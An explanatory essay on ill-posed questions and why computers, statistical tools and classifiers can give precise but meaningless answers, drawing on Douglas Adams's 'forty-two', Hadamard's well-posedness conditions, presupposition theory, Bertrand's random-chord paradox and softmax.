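# Precise but meaningless answers to ill-posed questions

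## Deep Thought's answer and what makes a question ill-posed

A question is ill-posed when it has no answer, has more than one, or has an answer that changes greatly after a slight change in the inputs. People who put ill-posed questions to calculators, statistical packages and language models often get an exact reply anyway, such as a figure to four decimal places, a date or a flat yes. Such a reply looks just like a good one. People have to re-examine the question to find out whether the reply means anything, and they are less inclined to do that when they already have an exact answer.

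The best-known example of a precise but meaningless answer comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comedy by the English writer Douglas Adams. A computer called Deep Thought works for seven and a half million years on the meaning of life and answers "forty-two". The conversation around the number is less often quoted, but it matters more here because Adams uses it to show fairly exactly what went wrong.

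### Forty-two

Adams first wrote the episode for BBC radio in 1978, as part of "Fit the Fourth" (plot summarised in British Comedy Guide's *The Primary Phase, Episode 4*), and used it again in the novel a year later. *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything* (Adams, 1979), a shortened reprint of the novel's chapters 25 to 28, begins with a race of hyperintelligent beings who are tired of bickering about the meaning of life and build a supercomputer, Deep Thought, to settle it. Two programmers, Lunkwill and Fook, switch the machine on and ask it for "the Answer". Deep Thought asks what they want the answer to, and they tell it life, the universe and everything. The computer calls this tricky, confirms that there is an answer, and warns them that the program will take a while to run.

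Seventy-five thousand generations later, two of their descendants, Loonquawl and Phouchg, hear the result. Loonquawl is appalled. Deep Thought replies that it checked the answer very thoroughly, and that the problem is that its makers have "never actually known what the question is". The two protest that it was the Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe and Everything. According to LitCharts' summary of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Deep Thought then asks them what that question is, and they have no satisfactory reply.

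The programmers had supplied only a topic and a grand title for it, which did not establish what would count as an answer. Brochhausen makes a similar point in *Don't Panic! It's the Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, observing that the beings only paraphrased their question and never put it into words. He connects this with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that any question that can be framed at all can also be answered. He also concludes that the project had to fail because logic and science cannot reach questions of ultimate meaning. That stronger claim isn't needed to explain the failure, since Lunkwill and Fook would have fared no better if they had asked for "the Answer" to an ordinary topic like railways. The computer also deserves some of the blame, though it omits this from its defence. It noticed the gap on the first day, asked about it, got no usable reply and started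 work anyway.

Deep Thought tells the beings that they will know what the answer means once they know what the question is, a line quoted on Oxford University Press's blog (2007). It offers to design a second computer to find the question. According to Shmoop's plot summary, *How It All Goes Down*, this computer, called Earth, is the size of a planet, has living things in its hardware and needs ten million years. Aliens called Vogons destroy it five minutes before the program is due to finish, as Fandom's page on the number recounts. In the sequel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Arthur Dent, one of the two human survivors, pulls Scrabble tiles at random from a bag, and they spell out a question: what is six multiplied by nine?

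Some readers have taken "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?" to be the Ultimate Question itself. If it is, forty-two is wrong by twelve, since six times nine is fifty-four. Until the answer had a question attached, nobody could show that it was wrong, and Deep Thought could claim to have checked it thoroughly.

Readers have tried to find a meaning in 42. In base 13, six times nine is written "42", because the numeral stands for four thirteens and two, or fifty-four. Adams replied that he might be a sorry case but did not write jokes in base 13. Another theory uses ASCII, the standard code for text characters, in which 42 is the asterisk; the answer to everything would then be whatever anyone likes. Adams rejected the theories in a newsgroup post, which the essay *Douglas Adams' 42* dates to 3 November 1993. In the text, which Myers quotes in *Anger and Protest in Douglas Adams*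 (2018), he wrote that the number was a joke. It had to be "an ordinary, smallish number", and he sat at his desk, stared into the garden and decided that 42 would do. Like Loonquawl and Phouchg, the theorists had an exact answer and looked for a question that would justify it.

### Two earlier stories

The American science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley had already imagined the opposite of Deep Thought. *Ask a Foolish Question* (Sheckley, 1953) describes Answerer, a machine built by a vanished race, which knows everything but can reply only to valid questions. Three parties cross space to consult it. Lek, whose people spend their lives gathering a substance called purple, asks what this work really means, and Answerer tells him the question is meaningless. Eighteen creatures who believe that there is no distance ask how things can then be in other places, and Answerer asks them to rephrase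 the question. When two humans, the physicist Morran and the biologist Lingman, ask what life is, Answerer says the question has no meaning because "life" picks out one part of a larger phenomenon. They also ask whether the universe is expanding and what death is, and Answerer replies that "expansion" does not apply and that it cannot explain death because death is an anthropomorphism.

Each of these questions rests on a presupposition, a claim that the question takes for granted and that must be true for any direct answer to be true. Lingman realizes this and explains it to Morran with a comparison. If someone asked him why he was born under Scorpio, in conjunction with Saturn, he could not answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with his birth.

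Sheckley blames both the visitors, whose assumptions are false, and Answerer's builders. Answerer reflects that they should have allowed for "semantic nonsense" and let it try to unravel what people ask. As built, it can only refuse. Refusing does less damage than answering "forty-two" would have done, because nobody leaves with a bogus result, and Lingman even learns that the basic assumptions of his science are wrong. He learns this because Answerer adds a few words about what is wrong with each question; Lek, who gets hardly any, leaves scornful. Still, the visitors gain very little, and Sheckley's closing line makes their failure sound inevitable by claiming that to ask a question, you must already know most of the answer. That claim is too strong. Someone who asks what six times nine makes has to know what multiplication is and that the reply will be a number, but that is much less than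 most of the answer.

In the fourteenth chapter of Norton Juster's children's novel *The Phantom Tollbooth* (1961), *The Dodecahedron Leads the Way*, a boy named Milo, a dog named Tock and an insect called the Humbug come to a fork on the road to Digitopolis, the land of numbers. They ask the Dodecahedron, a figure with twelve faces, which way to go. He replies with a long word problem about cars, speeds and distances that ends by asking which car arrives first and which road is best. "Seventeen!" shouts the Humbug. The problem asks for a road, so no number could have answered it. Later the Humbug frantically rechecks his figures and cannot find his mistake, though for all the reader knows the figures were correct.

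The Dodecahedron gives another example. If a beaver two feet long, with a tail of a foot and a half, can build a dam twelve feet high and six feet wide in two days, then building Boulder Dam requires a beaver sixty-eight feet long with a fifty-one-foot tail. Both lengths are thirty-four times the originals, so the beaver's proportions are unchanged. Scaling the dam by the same factor would make it 408 feet high, but the Dodecahedron never mentions Boulder Dam's height, so his figures don't show that the beaver suits the job. He also gives no reason to think that a beaver's output grows in step with its length. When Milo calls the calculation absurd, the Dodecahedron concedes that it may be and asks, "as long as the answer is right, who cares if the question is wrong?" He adds that anyone who wants sense will have to make it themselves.

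His reasoning is partly defensible. A mathematics-learning blog at the University of Adelaide reads the passage as a picture of how mathematicians think, as people interested in the problem rather than its usefulness. The calculation is harmless as a conditional (if dams scale with beavers, then this is the beaver), because it makes no claim about any real dam. It becomes harmful when somebody forgets the "if" and acts on the answer. Engineers are in roughly that position when they train a learning system on an objective that misses what they intended.

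### Garbage in, garbage out

The programmers' proverb about worthless output, "garbage in, garbage out", fits forty-two badly, as the proverb's history shows.

The idea behind "garbage in, garbage out" is much older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled in his 1864 memoirs that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him the same question. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* quotes it: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage said he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question, but it is more ambiguous than foolish. The answer is yes if "right" means correct for the figures entered, and no if it means correct for the figures that should have been entered.

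Babbage tried to partly accommodate them by explaining that he could build his Analytical Engine, the more ambitious of his designs, so that someone could stop it, turn any wheel to a different digit, and still get a correct result from the next calculation. He considered this feature useless because the mechanism should be kept locked behind glass.

The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" had reached print by 10 November 1957, when *The Hammond Times* of Indiana ran a report on the Army's computer mathematicians. The text is in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022). Nobody knows who coined the phrase. George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer, believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, but he was unsure and asked a blog's readers whether he was right. Atlas Obscura points out that the Hammond article is earlier. The phrase soon spread outside the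 Army. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, records a consultant using it in a business journal in 1959.

William D. Mellin, the specialist whom the Hammond reporter interviewed, was complaining about sloppy programming, not data. If the programmer made mistakes, the machine would too, because it could not think for itself. By October 1961 the meaning had shifted. A Virginia newspaper applied the phrase to the quality of the information going into a naval supply centre's computer, and this is the meaning that lasted. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* gives it as the rule that the results of a computation are only as reliable as the data.

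In February 1964 *The Cincinnati Enquirer* reported a new variant of GIGO, GIGOAMS, for "garbage in, garbage out, at machine speed". The newspaper applied it to a question that fails to get the specific information someone wants from a computer. The word would have suited Lunkwill and Fook's request, but the shorter form became common. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists a later variation, "garbage in, gospel out", in its entry *GIGO* as a sardonic comment on people who trust a result too much because it came from a computer.

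### Bad data, bad procedure, bad question

A courier has five parcels, addressed to the centres of Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Adelaide and Perth. They weigh 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilograms, so their mean weight is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 kilograms.

If a clerk types 60 instead of 6 for the last parcel, the mean will be 74 ÷ 5 = 14.8 kilograms. The division is correct but the data are wrong, which is the case "garbage in, garbage out" describes. If the clerk has the right weights but mistakenly adds them up to 25, the mean will be 5 kilograms. The error is then in the procedure, as in Mellin's 1957 complaint.

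The clerk then averages the next column, which lists the postcodes 2000, 3000, 4000, 5000 and 6000. The entries and the arithmetic are correct, and the mean, 4000, is a real postcode, Brisbane's. But Brisbane is not the average destination in any sense a courier could use, because postcodes are labels and the differences between them don't measure anything on the ground. If the post office swapped the codes of Brisbane and Adelaide, every parcel would still follow the same route and the mean would still be 4000, but the "average destination" would now be Adelaide.

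Checking the work exposes the first two errors. Reweighing the last parcel reveals the mistyped 60, and repeating the addition reveals the false total. But the clerk can keep rechecking the postcodes and find nothing wrong, just as the Humbug found nothing wrong in his figures. It helps to ask a different question, such as which city receives the most parcels, or which depot site would minimize the total driving distance.

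Whether the third case is an ill-posed question or only another bad procedure depends on what the clerk wanted. If the clerk was trying to find the depot and averaged the postcodes as a clumsy way to do it, the question was good and the formula didn't fit it. If the clerk wanted "the average postcode" and had nothing further in mind, no formula would be suitable, because nothing about the parcels determines what the result should be.

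The parcels also show the difference between precision and accuracy. *Precision* is the fineness of an answer, so "14.8" is more precise than "about 15". (Laboratory scientists also use the word for the agreement between repeated measurements.) *Accuracy* is closeness to the true value. For the mean weight, 14.8 kilograms is precise but badly inaccurate, while "somewhere around 4" is vague but accurate. An answer is *meaningful* when it answers a definite question, so that something settles whether it is right. Only a meaningful answer can be accurate, because otherwise there is no true value for it to be close to. A meaningless answer can still be precise, because anyone can add digits to a number.

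People gave precise figures for doubtful quantities long before computers existed. Frieze's *Creation Theory* reports that in 1583 Johann Weyer calculated the number of devils and demons in Hell at 7,405,926, which is 1,111 times 6,666. Four years later Sigmund Feyerabend raised the figure to at least 2,665,866,746,644, about 360,000 times as many. For a reader who does not believe in demons, the question has a false premise, that demons exist. A believer may hold that there is a true count, in which case one figure is closer to it than the other, but nobody can tell which from the digits. Adams avoided numbers that inspire awe and told an interviewer that he wanted a workaday one, "an un-frightening number".

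### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians have a stricter test for whether a problem is well-posed. Early in the twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician who worked on the equations of physics, argued that a problem must meet certain conditions before its solution can describe anything physical. In their usual modern form, the conditions are that a solution must exist, be unique and be stable. A problem is well-posed if it meets all three conditions; otherwise it is ill-posed.

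Existence means that there is a solution. The question "Which real number, multiplied by itself, gives −1?" has none. A machine can sometimes signal that there is no solution. Part of Babbage's earlier design, the Difference Engine, had bells that he could set to ring when a column of results, or the differences between successive results, passed from positive to negative. One bell marked the points where a formula reached zero. Another rang as a warning when he tried a formula that no real number brings to zero, which he described as having impossible roots.

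Uniqueness means that there is only one solution. The question "Which number, multiplied by itself, gives 9?" has two, 3 and −3, and adding the word "positive" would leave only 3. Questions that fail this condition are often underspecified, meaning that they leave out information needed to fix a single answer. The omission can be hard to spot, as in the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand's question about a "random" chord of a circle, which has several defensible answers.

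Stability means that a slight change in the inputs makes only a slight change in the solution. Take the pair of equations

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. This is the only solution. Changing the last figure from 2.001 to 2.002, a shift of about one part in two thousand, gives 0.001y = 0.002, so y = 2 and x = 0. If the 2.001 came from an instrument that is reliable only to the second decimal place, the exact solution x = 1, y = 1 is useless, even though it is correct for the equations as written.

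These conditions can only test a problem that has been stated in full, and Lunkwill and Fook never stated one. The clerk did, and calculating the mean of the five postcodes is well-posed, because every list of five numbers has exactly one mean and changing any entry by 1 moves the mean by only 0.2. But the clerk wanted to know where the parcels go on average. That question fails the second condition, because each way of numbering the cities gives a different place and nothing in the question determines which numbering to use.

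## Checking whether a question has exactly one answer

Hadamard's conditions are easy to apply to an equation, but a question in ordinary words can break them less visibly. It may rest on a false assumption, apply a word to the wrong kind of thing, leave out needed information, have two readings, make conflicting demands, or have an answer that changes too much when its inputs change slightly. The asker can test for each of these defects without already knowing the answer.

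### False presuppositions

"Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, yes and no, but neither is useful if the meeting never took place. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, who worked on the logic of questions, precisely defined what a question presupposes in 1976. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if and only if the truth of that statement is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" therefore presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Someone who denies a presupposition, for example by replying that the meeting did not take place, gives a corrective answer. Belnap and Steel do not count this as a direct answer, and a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes cannot record it.

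One can find a question's presuppositions by turning it into a statement and checking what the statement and its negation both imply. Gawron (2010), in *Presupposition*, illustrates the test with "The king of France is bald". Both this sentence and "The king of France is not bald" imply that France has a king. The test also works on loaded questions, such as "Why did Zeke cheat on his Logic exam?", an example in *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*. One possible answer is that he cheated because he was short of time. Saying that this was his reason for cheating and saying that it was not both imply that he cheated, so anyone who discusses his motives has accepted that he did.

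In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo uses a quicker check. A person who hears "I don't have to pick up my guru after all" can reply, "hold on a minute, you have a guru?" The interruption sounds natural because the speaker took the guru's existence for granted.

The king of France comes from a 1905 essay by Bertrand Russell, and philosophers still disagree about him. Russell took "The present king of France is bald" to make three claims at once: that France has at least one king now, that it has at most one, and that he is bald. Since France has no king, the sentence is false. P. F. Strawson attacked this analysis in 1950. He held that a speaker who uses the sentence does not assert that there is a king but presupposes it, and that without a king the question whether the sentence is true or false "does not arise", in the words that the encyclopedia article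 *Presupposition* quotes. (Strawson's own king was wise, not bald, and Łukowski, Olszewski and Rudnicki wonder whether he was being polite.)

The two views imply different replies to "Is the present king of France bald?" For Russell, "no" is true if it means that there is no such bald king, and false if it means that there is a king and he has hair. For Strawson, neither "yes" nor "no" is true, and the only correct reply is that France has no king. The disagreement also affects whether the question has a presupposition in Belnap and Steel's sense, because if "no" can be true without a king, a true answer doesn't require one. But someone who hears only "no" will probably conclude that the king has hair. "No, because France has no king" avoids that, and so does "France has no king", which both philosophers would accept.

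Ordinary judgement doesn't settle the dispute. Strawson's view seems plausible for the bald king, but as PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* notes, it is much less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair". Anyone who sees that the chair is empty can call the sentence false. Yablo argues that not every failed presupposition ruins what a person says. The same holds for questions. If a traveller asks when the 9.15 from platform 2 gets in, and the train leaves from platform 3, the arrival time is unaffected. So after finding a false presupposition, it is worth removing it and checking whether there is still a question to answer. The traveller's question can be answered without mentioning the platform, but the question of whether the King of France is bald can't be answered without a king.

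### Category mistakes

"What colour is the number two?" asks for the colour of something that cannot have one. Philosophers call this a category mistake, a term Gilbert Ryle coined. Ryle contrasted "Saturday is in bed" with "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" and argued that the oddness of the first sentence shows that days and people belong to different categories. He hoped to dissolve philosophical problems by identifying such mistakes, including the problem of how mind and body are related.

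Nobody has produced a satisfactory definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* considers a dictionary's definition of it as giving something a quality that properly belongs to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", this definition wrongly includes "Two is odd", which gives two a quality that only odd numbers have but is just false. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with "The number two is blue". Most linguists seem to regard such sentences as grammatical but meaningless, a verdict W. V. Quine dismissed as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Others say that the sentence has a meaning but no truth value, or that it has a false presupposition.

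The negation test gives the last suggestion some support, since "The number two isn't blue" sounds as odd as "The number two is blue". Negation therefore cannot distinguish a category mistake from the case of the king of France. A better test is to ask what would have to change for the question to have a true answer. If France crowned a king, the question of whether he is bald would have one, but no event or discovery would give the number two a colour.

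The test applies to what the asker means, not to the literal words. A pool player who asks what colour the number two is means the ball, which is blue. An ordinary word can also make an ill-posed question look sensible, as "average" did for the clerk with the postcodes.

### Missing information and several readings

Even a question about real things can leave out too much to have an answer. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (Shackel 2007) gives the example "what is the weight of Fred". If the conversation hasn't singled out one Fred, the question doesn't yet have an answer. If the asker says he means Freds in general, the question has no meaning, because there is no such person as Fred in general.

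The test for missing information is to describe two situations that both fit everything in the question but give different answers. Suppose someone asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres. A square with 5-metre sides and a rectangle measuring 9 metres by 1 both have that perimeter, but their areas are 25 and 9 square metres. One such pair is enough to show that the question is underspecified, and it also shows what to ask for, in this case the length of a side. The same test shows that the old classroom puzzle that lists the animals on a ship and asks for the captain's age is underspecified too.

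A complete question can still have two readings. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be a yes-or-no question about whether he lives in any of the three countries, or a request to say which one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the second reading presupposes that he lives in one of them. If Jones lives in Portugal, "no" is a direct answer on the first reading, but on the second it corrects the presupposition. One way to test for several readings is to rephrase the question in as many ways as seem natural and answer each version, since the ambiguity matters only if the answers differ.

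A question can have several answers without having several meanings. Shackel compares two cases in which someone asks "how can I get to the bank". If nobody knows whether the speaker wants a riverside or a financial institution, there are two questions. If everybody knows that he wants the riverside and there are two paths to it, there is one question with two answers, and he can take either path. A long dispute in the theory of probability depends on this distinction.

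### A random chord of a circle

In 1888 Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, that is, a straight line joining two points on the circumference. Draw an equilateral triangle inside the circle with its corners on the circumference. If someone picks a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers turned the question round.)

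Let the circle have radius 1. A chord whose midpoint lies at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*²), by Pythagoras's theorem. The sides of the triangle have length √3 and lie at distance 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. This geometry is undisputed, but "at random" has at least three reasonable interpretations.

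The *endpoint method* starts with a fixed point on the circumference as one end of the chord, and the chord's direction is random. The chord can make any angle between 0° and 180° with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle at that point. If the triangle has a corner at the same point, its two sides there make angles of 60° and 120° with the tangent. The chord is longer than a side only if it runs between them, which covers 60° of the 180°, so the probability is 1/3.

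In the radius method, you pick a radius in any direction, pick a point along it at random, and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius at that point, which is the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if the point falls on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

The *midpoint method* selects a chord by picking a point at random inside the circle. Apart from the centre, each point is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a concentric circle of radius 1/2. The smaller circle has an area of π/4 and the whole circle has an area of π, so the probability is 1/4.

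The methods disagree because they spread the midpoints differently:

| Method | What is equally likely | Chance that the midpoint is within *r* of the centre | Chance of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | equal ranges of angle | (2/π) arcsin *r* | 1/3 |
| Radius | equal lengths of the radius | *r* | 1/2 |
| Midpoint | equal areas of the circle | *r*² | 1/4 |

A smaller target widens the relative gap between the methods. The chance that the chord's midpoint falls within a tenth of a radius of the centre is 10 per cent by the radius method, about 6.4 per cent by the endpoint method and 1 per cent by the midpoint method.

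Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is false, none is exact, and the question is ill-posed. He was attacking what philosophers now call the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we know of no reason to prefer one to another. Each method applies this rule to something different. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle. On its account, indifference requires only that turning the circle makes no difference, and far more than three methods meet that requirement.

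### Whether symmetry can pick one answer

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bertrand had given up too early. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he restated the question in terms of long straws tossed onto a circle on the floor. He argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on anything the question leaves open, such as the time of day, the direction an observer faces, or the size or position of the circle.

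If the answer can't depend on the observer's direction, the spread of midpoints must be the same all the way round the centre, but this condition alone requires nothing more. Requiring the same answer for circles of any size narrows the options further. If we draw a smaller circle with the same centre, a straw that crosses it makes a chord of both circles, and the pattern in the small circle must be a scaled-down copy of the pattern in the large one. Jaynes showed that, if the large circle has radius 1, the chance of a midpoint within *r* of the centre must then be *r* to some power *q*. This rules out the endpoint method, whose formula is not a power of *r*. But *q* is not fixed, so the chance of a longer chord, (1/2) to the power *q*, can still be any number between 0 and 1.

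Requiring the answer to be the same wherever the circle is placed leaves only one answer. If the circle moves a little to one side, a straw that crosses both the old circle and the new one has a midpoint in each, at different distances from the two centres. Jaynes required corresponding sets of midpoints to have equal probabilities, and found that this holds only when *q* = 1. The radius method has *q* = 1, so the answer is 1/2. The midpoint method has *q* = 2, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

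Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws at it. The lengths of 128 chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes argued that this was to be expected, because any other pattern would vary from circle to circle, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce that variation.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes needed the straws to decide what "position makes no difference" meant, although he presented them as a test of an abstract argument about symmetry. When the circle moves, the straw stays where it is and the chord's midpoint changes. Drory imagines throwing darts instead, each with a straw that can turn around it. The dart marks the midpoint, and the thrower turns the straw until the chord is centred on the dart. If the circle moves now, the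 midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. Requiring that position make no difference then gives *q* = 2 and an answer of 1/4. With a spinner that picks a point on the circumference and then a direction, the same three symmetries give 1/3.

Drory also did an experiment in which he picked a random point on the circumference of a circle, stood a thin pointed stick on it and let go. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these falls (a proportion of 0.339) marked a chord longer than the side of the triangle. A probability of 1/3 would give 121 long chords and a probability of 1/2 about 181, so the result clearly favours 1/3. It does not refute Jaynes's experiment, because a stick pivoting on the edge of a circle and a straw falling from above are different physical processes.

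Shackel had made a related objection eight years earlier. Bertrand asked about any circle and did not require a chord of one circle to line up with a chord of another. Jaynes's argument depends on this alignment, because it concerns long lines that cross many circles. Shackel concludes that Jaynes solved a restricted version of the problem.

The obvious response, which the philosopher Louis Marinoff defended in 1994, is that Bertrand's wording conflates several good questions, one for each method. Shackel rejects this too. He thinks Bertrand asked one clear question, about random choice in general, like the man who has two paths to the riverside. The principle of indifference is supposed to handle ignorance, including ignorance of the method. If it works only after somebody has specified the method, it doesn't do what its supporters intended.

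Treating the methods as equally likely does not produce a unique answer. Averaging the three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.361, but if Drory's stick counts as a fourth method, the average falls to 17/48, or about 0.354. The question does not specify how many methods there are or how to weight them. Shackel shows that there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to chords and no natural way to treat them all as equally likely, so Bertrand's problem arises again in choosing among the methods.

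Some philosophers have tried to eliminate answers one at a time. Shackel rejects 1/4 because the midpoint method represents all the diameters by a single point, the centre, and so gives them zero probability. Drory avoids the problem by asking only about chords that are not diameters, which leaves all three answers unchanged. The endpoint and radius methods also give the diameters zero probability, since a diameter requires exactly one angle or exactly one distance, so this can hardly be what is wrong with the midpoint method. Franz Brentano thought 1/4 was the only right answer. According to *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel 2024), he noticed that when the circle turns, the midpoints of the shorter chords travel on average three times as far as those of the longer ones. He therefore counted the shorter chords three times, which changes the radius method's ratio of longer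 to shorter chords from 1:1 to 1:3 and its answer to 1/4. Shackel applies the same correction to the endpoint method, where the ratio changes from 1:2 to 1:6, and gets 1/7.

The dispute over the principle continues. In his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel proposes restricting the cases to which the principle applies. But someone who needs a probability for a decision doesn't have to wait for the dispute to be settled. Drory's argument shows that symmetry doesn't determine which method to use, so the person has to find out how the chords will be produced. If they come from straws that fall independently of the circle, the answer is 1/2, and Jaynes's reasoning is a good way to find it.

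Jaynes admitted that he could not extend his approach to another old puzzle. A mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If every proportion of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If instead every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture with three-quarters wine has a ratio of 1/3. Jaynes suggested that it may be more useful to describe the puzzle as requiring too much of an answer than, as most people would, as providing too little information. It leaves so many things unspecified that no answer can hold for every way of specifying them.

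### Contradictory and unstable conditions

The conditions in a question can also openly conflict. Suppose someone wants the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres and an area of 30 square metres. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but no rectangle meets both, because the largest rectangle with that perimeter is a square with an area of 25 square metres. A formula can still give an answer. If one side is *w*, the other is 10 − *w*, and the area condition becomes *w*² − 10*w* + 30 = 0. Software that handles complex numbers returns 5 ± 2.236*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These solutions satisfy the equation and can be calculated to any number of decimal places, but the side of a rectangle cannot have a complex length.

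One can test a question by trying to construct a single example that meets all the conditions. If that fails, the next step is to drop the conditions one at a time and see when an example becomes possible. Here, dropping either condition makes one possible. Which one to give up depends on whether the fencing or the land matters more to the asker.

The pair of equations used earlier to illustrate stability becomes even more delicate when its lines are closer to parallel:

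x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is still x = 1, y = 1, but changing 2.0001 to 2.0002, a difference of one part in twenty thousand, now moves it to x = 0, y = 2. Solving for y means dividing by 0.0001, which multiplies any error in the 2.0001 by ten thousand. If an instrument measured that value and rounded it to four decimal places, the true value could be anything from 2.00005 to 2.00015, and y could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

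People often check a solution by substituting it back into the equations, but that helps little here. With x = 0 and y = 2, the first equation of the original pair holds exactly, and the second gives 2.0002 instead of 2.0001. Most people would call that a rounding error and accept the answer, even though y is double its correct value and x should not be zero.

A better test is to change each input by its likely error, solve again, and compare the answers. In these equations, changing the last figure changes x and y, but their sum stays at 2 however much they move. The answer to "What is x + y?" is therefore stable enough to report, but the value of x alone is not.

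Instability is closely related to the other defects. Replacing 1.0001 with 1 leaves x + y on the left of both equations. If both right-hand sides are 2, the equations are identical and have infinitely many solutions. If one is 2 and the other 2.0001, they contradict each other and have none. Rounding the original figures to three decimal places therefore turns a question with one answer into a question with infinitely many. Mathematicians can remedy this with regularisation, which adds an assumption to select an answer, but that assumption needs its own justification.

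### What would count as a wrong answer

When it isn't clear which defect to look for, a more general test is to ask what would count as a wrong answer. Someone who asks for the area of a specific field can say what would show a figure to be wrong, even if nobody has measured the field. Lunkwill and Fook could not have said what would show forty-two to be wrong. If "red" is no more wrong than "blue" as the colour of the number two, the question isn't about colour. The answer 1/2 is wrong for Drory's sticks but right for Jaynes's straws, so nothing makes it wrong for a "random chord" until someone specifies how the chord is produced.

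A question can have exactly one answer even if nobody can find it. "How many people were in London at noon on 1 June 1750?" has one right answer once "in London" has a boundary, although no surviving record is likely to show what it is. The test does not detect instability. The unstable pair of equations passes because only one pair of values solves it.

Vague questions pass this check only in part, but many are still worth asking. In "Is John tall?", the word "tall" has no sharp boundary, and at some heights neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly wrong. But "yes" is wrong if John is an adult of 1.50 metres, and "no" is wrong if he is 2.05. That is enough to choose someone to reach a high shelf, but it does not support the reply that John is "73.4 per cent tall", which is more precise than the question allows. A sensible answer is about as vague as the question, or else explains which more precise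 question it answers instead.

Some questions that look too incomplete to answer also turn out to have good answers. Jaynes's favourite example was the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flowing. Viscosity depends on how the molecules are arranged, and someone can know the number of molecules, the volume, the total energy and the forces between the molecules without knowing the arrangement. By the test of two situations, the question is underspecified. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell answered it anyway, by judging which arrangements were equally possible. His prediction about how viscosity depends on density seemed at first to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Jaynes concluded that we should presume a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. That is a reasonable way to begin work, but experiments on a real gas could have proved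 Maxwell wrong, and anyone who puts a number on Bertrand's chord has no such check.

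## Finding where a procedure supplied what the question left out

A procedure that always returns a number will return one even for an ill-posed question. Some part of the procedure then supplies what the question left out, and the result usually shows no sign of this. That part may be a list of permitted outputs that omits "no answer", a rule that assigns a value where the ordinary calculation fails, or an assumption that selects one answer from many. Someone who has an exact answer can test for all of these without examining the procedure's inner workings.

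### Scores that must add up to 1

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and horse. A typical classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on up to *z*ₖ, the probability of class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₖ)

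where e is about 2.718. Suppose a picture scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Softmax makes these probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are. They are therefore an answer to the question "If this is a cat, a dog or a horse, which is it?", even when the image shows none of the three. A photograph of a teapot also gets three probabilities, the largest of which is at least one-third.

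Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, although three very low scores might have indicated that the teapot was none of the three animals. Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so scores of −98, −99 and −100 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. Multiplying the original scores by ten, however, gives 20, 10 and 0 and raises the probability of the first class to 0.99995. The formula uses only the scores, so any image with the same scores gets the same probabilities, even a screen of static.

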